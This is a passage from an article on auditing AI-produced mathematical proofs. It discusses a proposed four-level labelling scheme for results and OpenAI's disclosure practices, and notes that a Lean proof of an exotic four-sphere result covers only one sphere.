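The case also shows why DeMillo and Lipton's worry remains reasonable for most of the release. Landau-Siegel zeros are famous, so volunteers were eager to work on them. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal, who had spent decades on the problem, found the proof "quite emotional". An obscure theorem from the same release may never be read by anyone that interested in it.

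For such theorems, Kallel and El Louadi propose making the statement audit a named job, with credit and, where possible, pay. They also suggest that each result carry one of four labels:

1. The kernel has accepted the proof.
2. The statement is also in a separate file, ready for an audit.
3. A named specialist has audited the statement.
4. Somebody has also argued in print that it matches the original question.

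They place the August release at the second level. The May result effectively reached the fourth level, because nine mathematicians had made the argument readable to others.

OpenAI has taken some related steps. It consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the October release, disclosed how many problems it had attempted, and promised to fund workshops on major results by AI. It is too early to know whether the workshops will produce more digests like those for Landau-Siegel zeros.

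OpenAI's papers of December 4 show why each claim needs its own label. They disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the Lean proof covers one such sphere, while the argument that there are infinitely many appears only in the manuscripts. One sphere is enough to disprove the conjecture, but a mathematician who needs the result for infinitely many still has to read the manuscripts.
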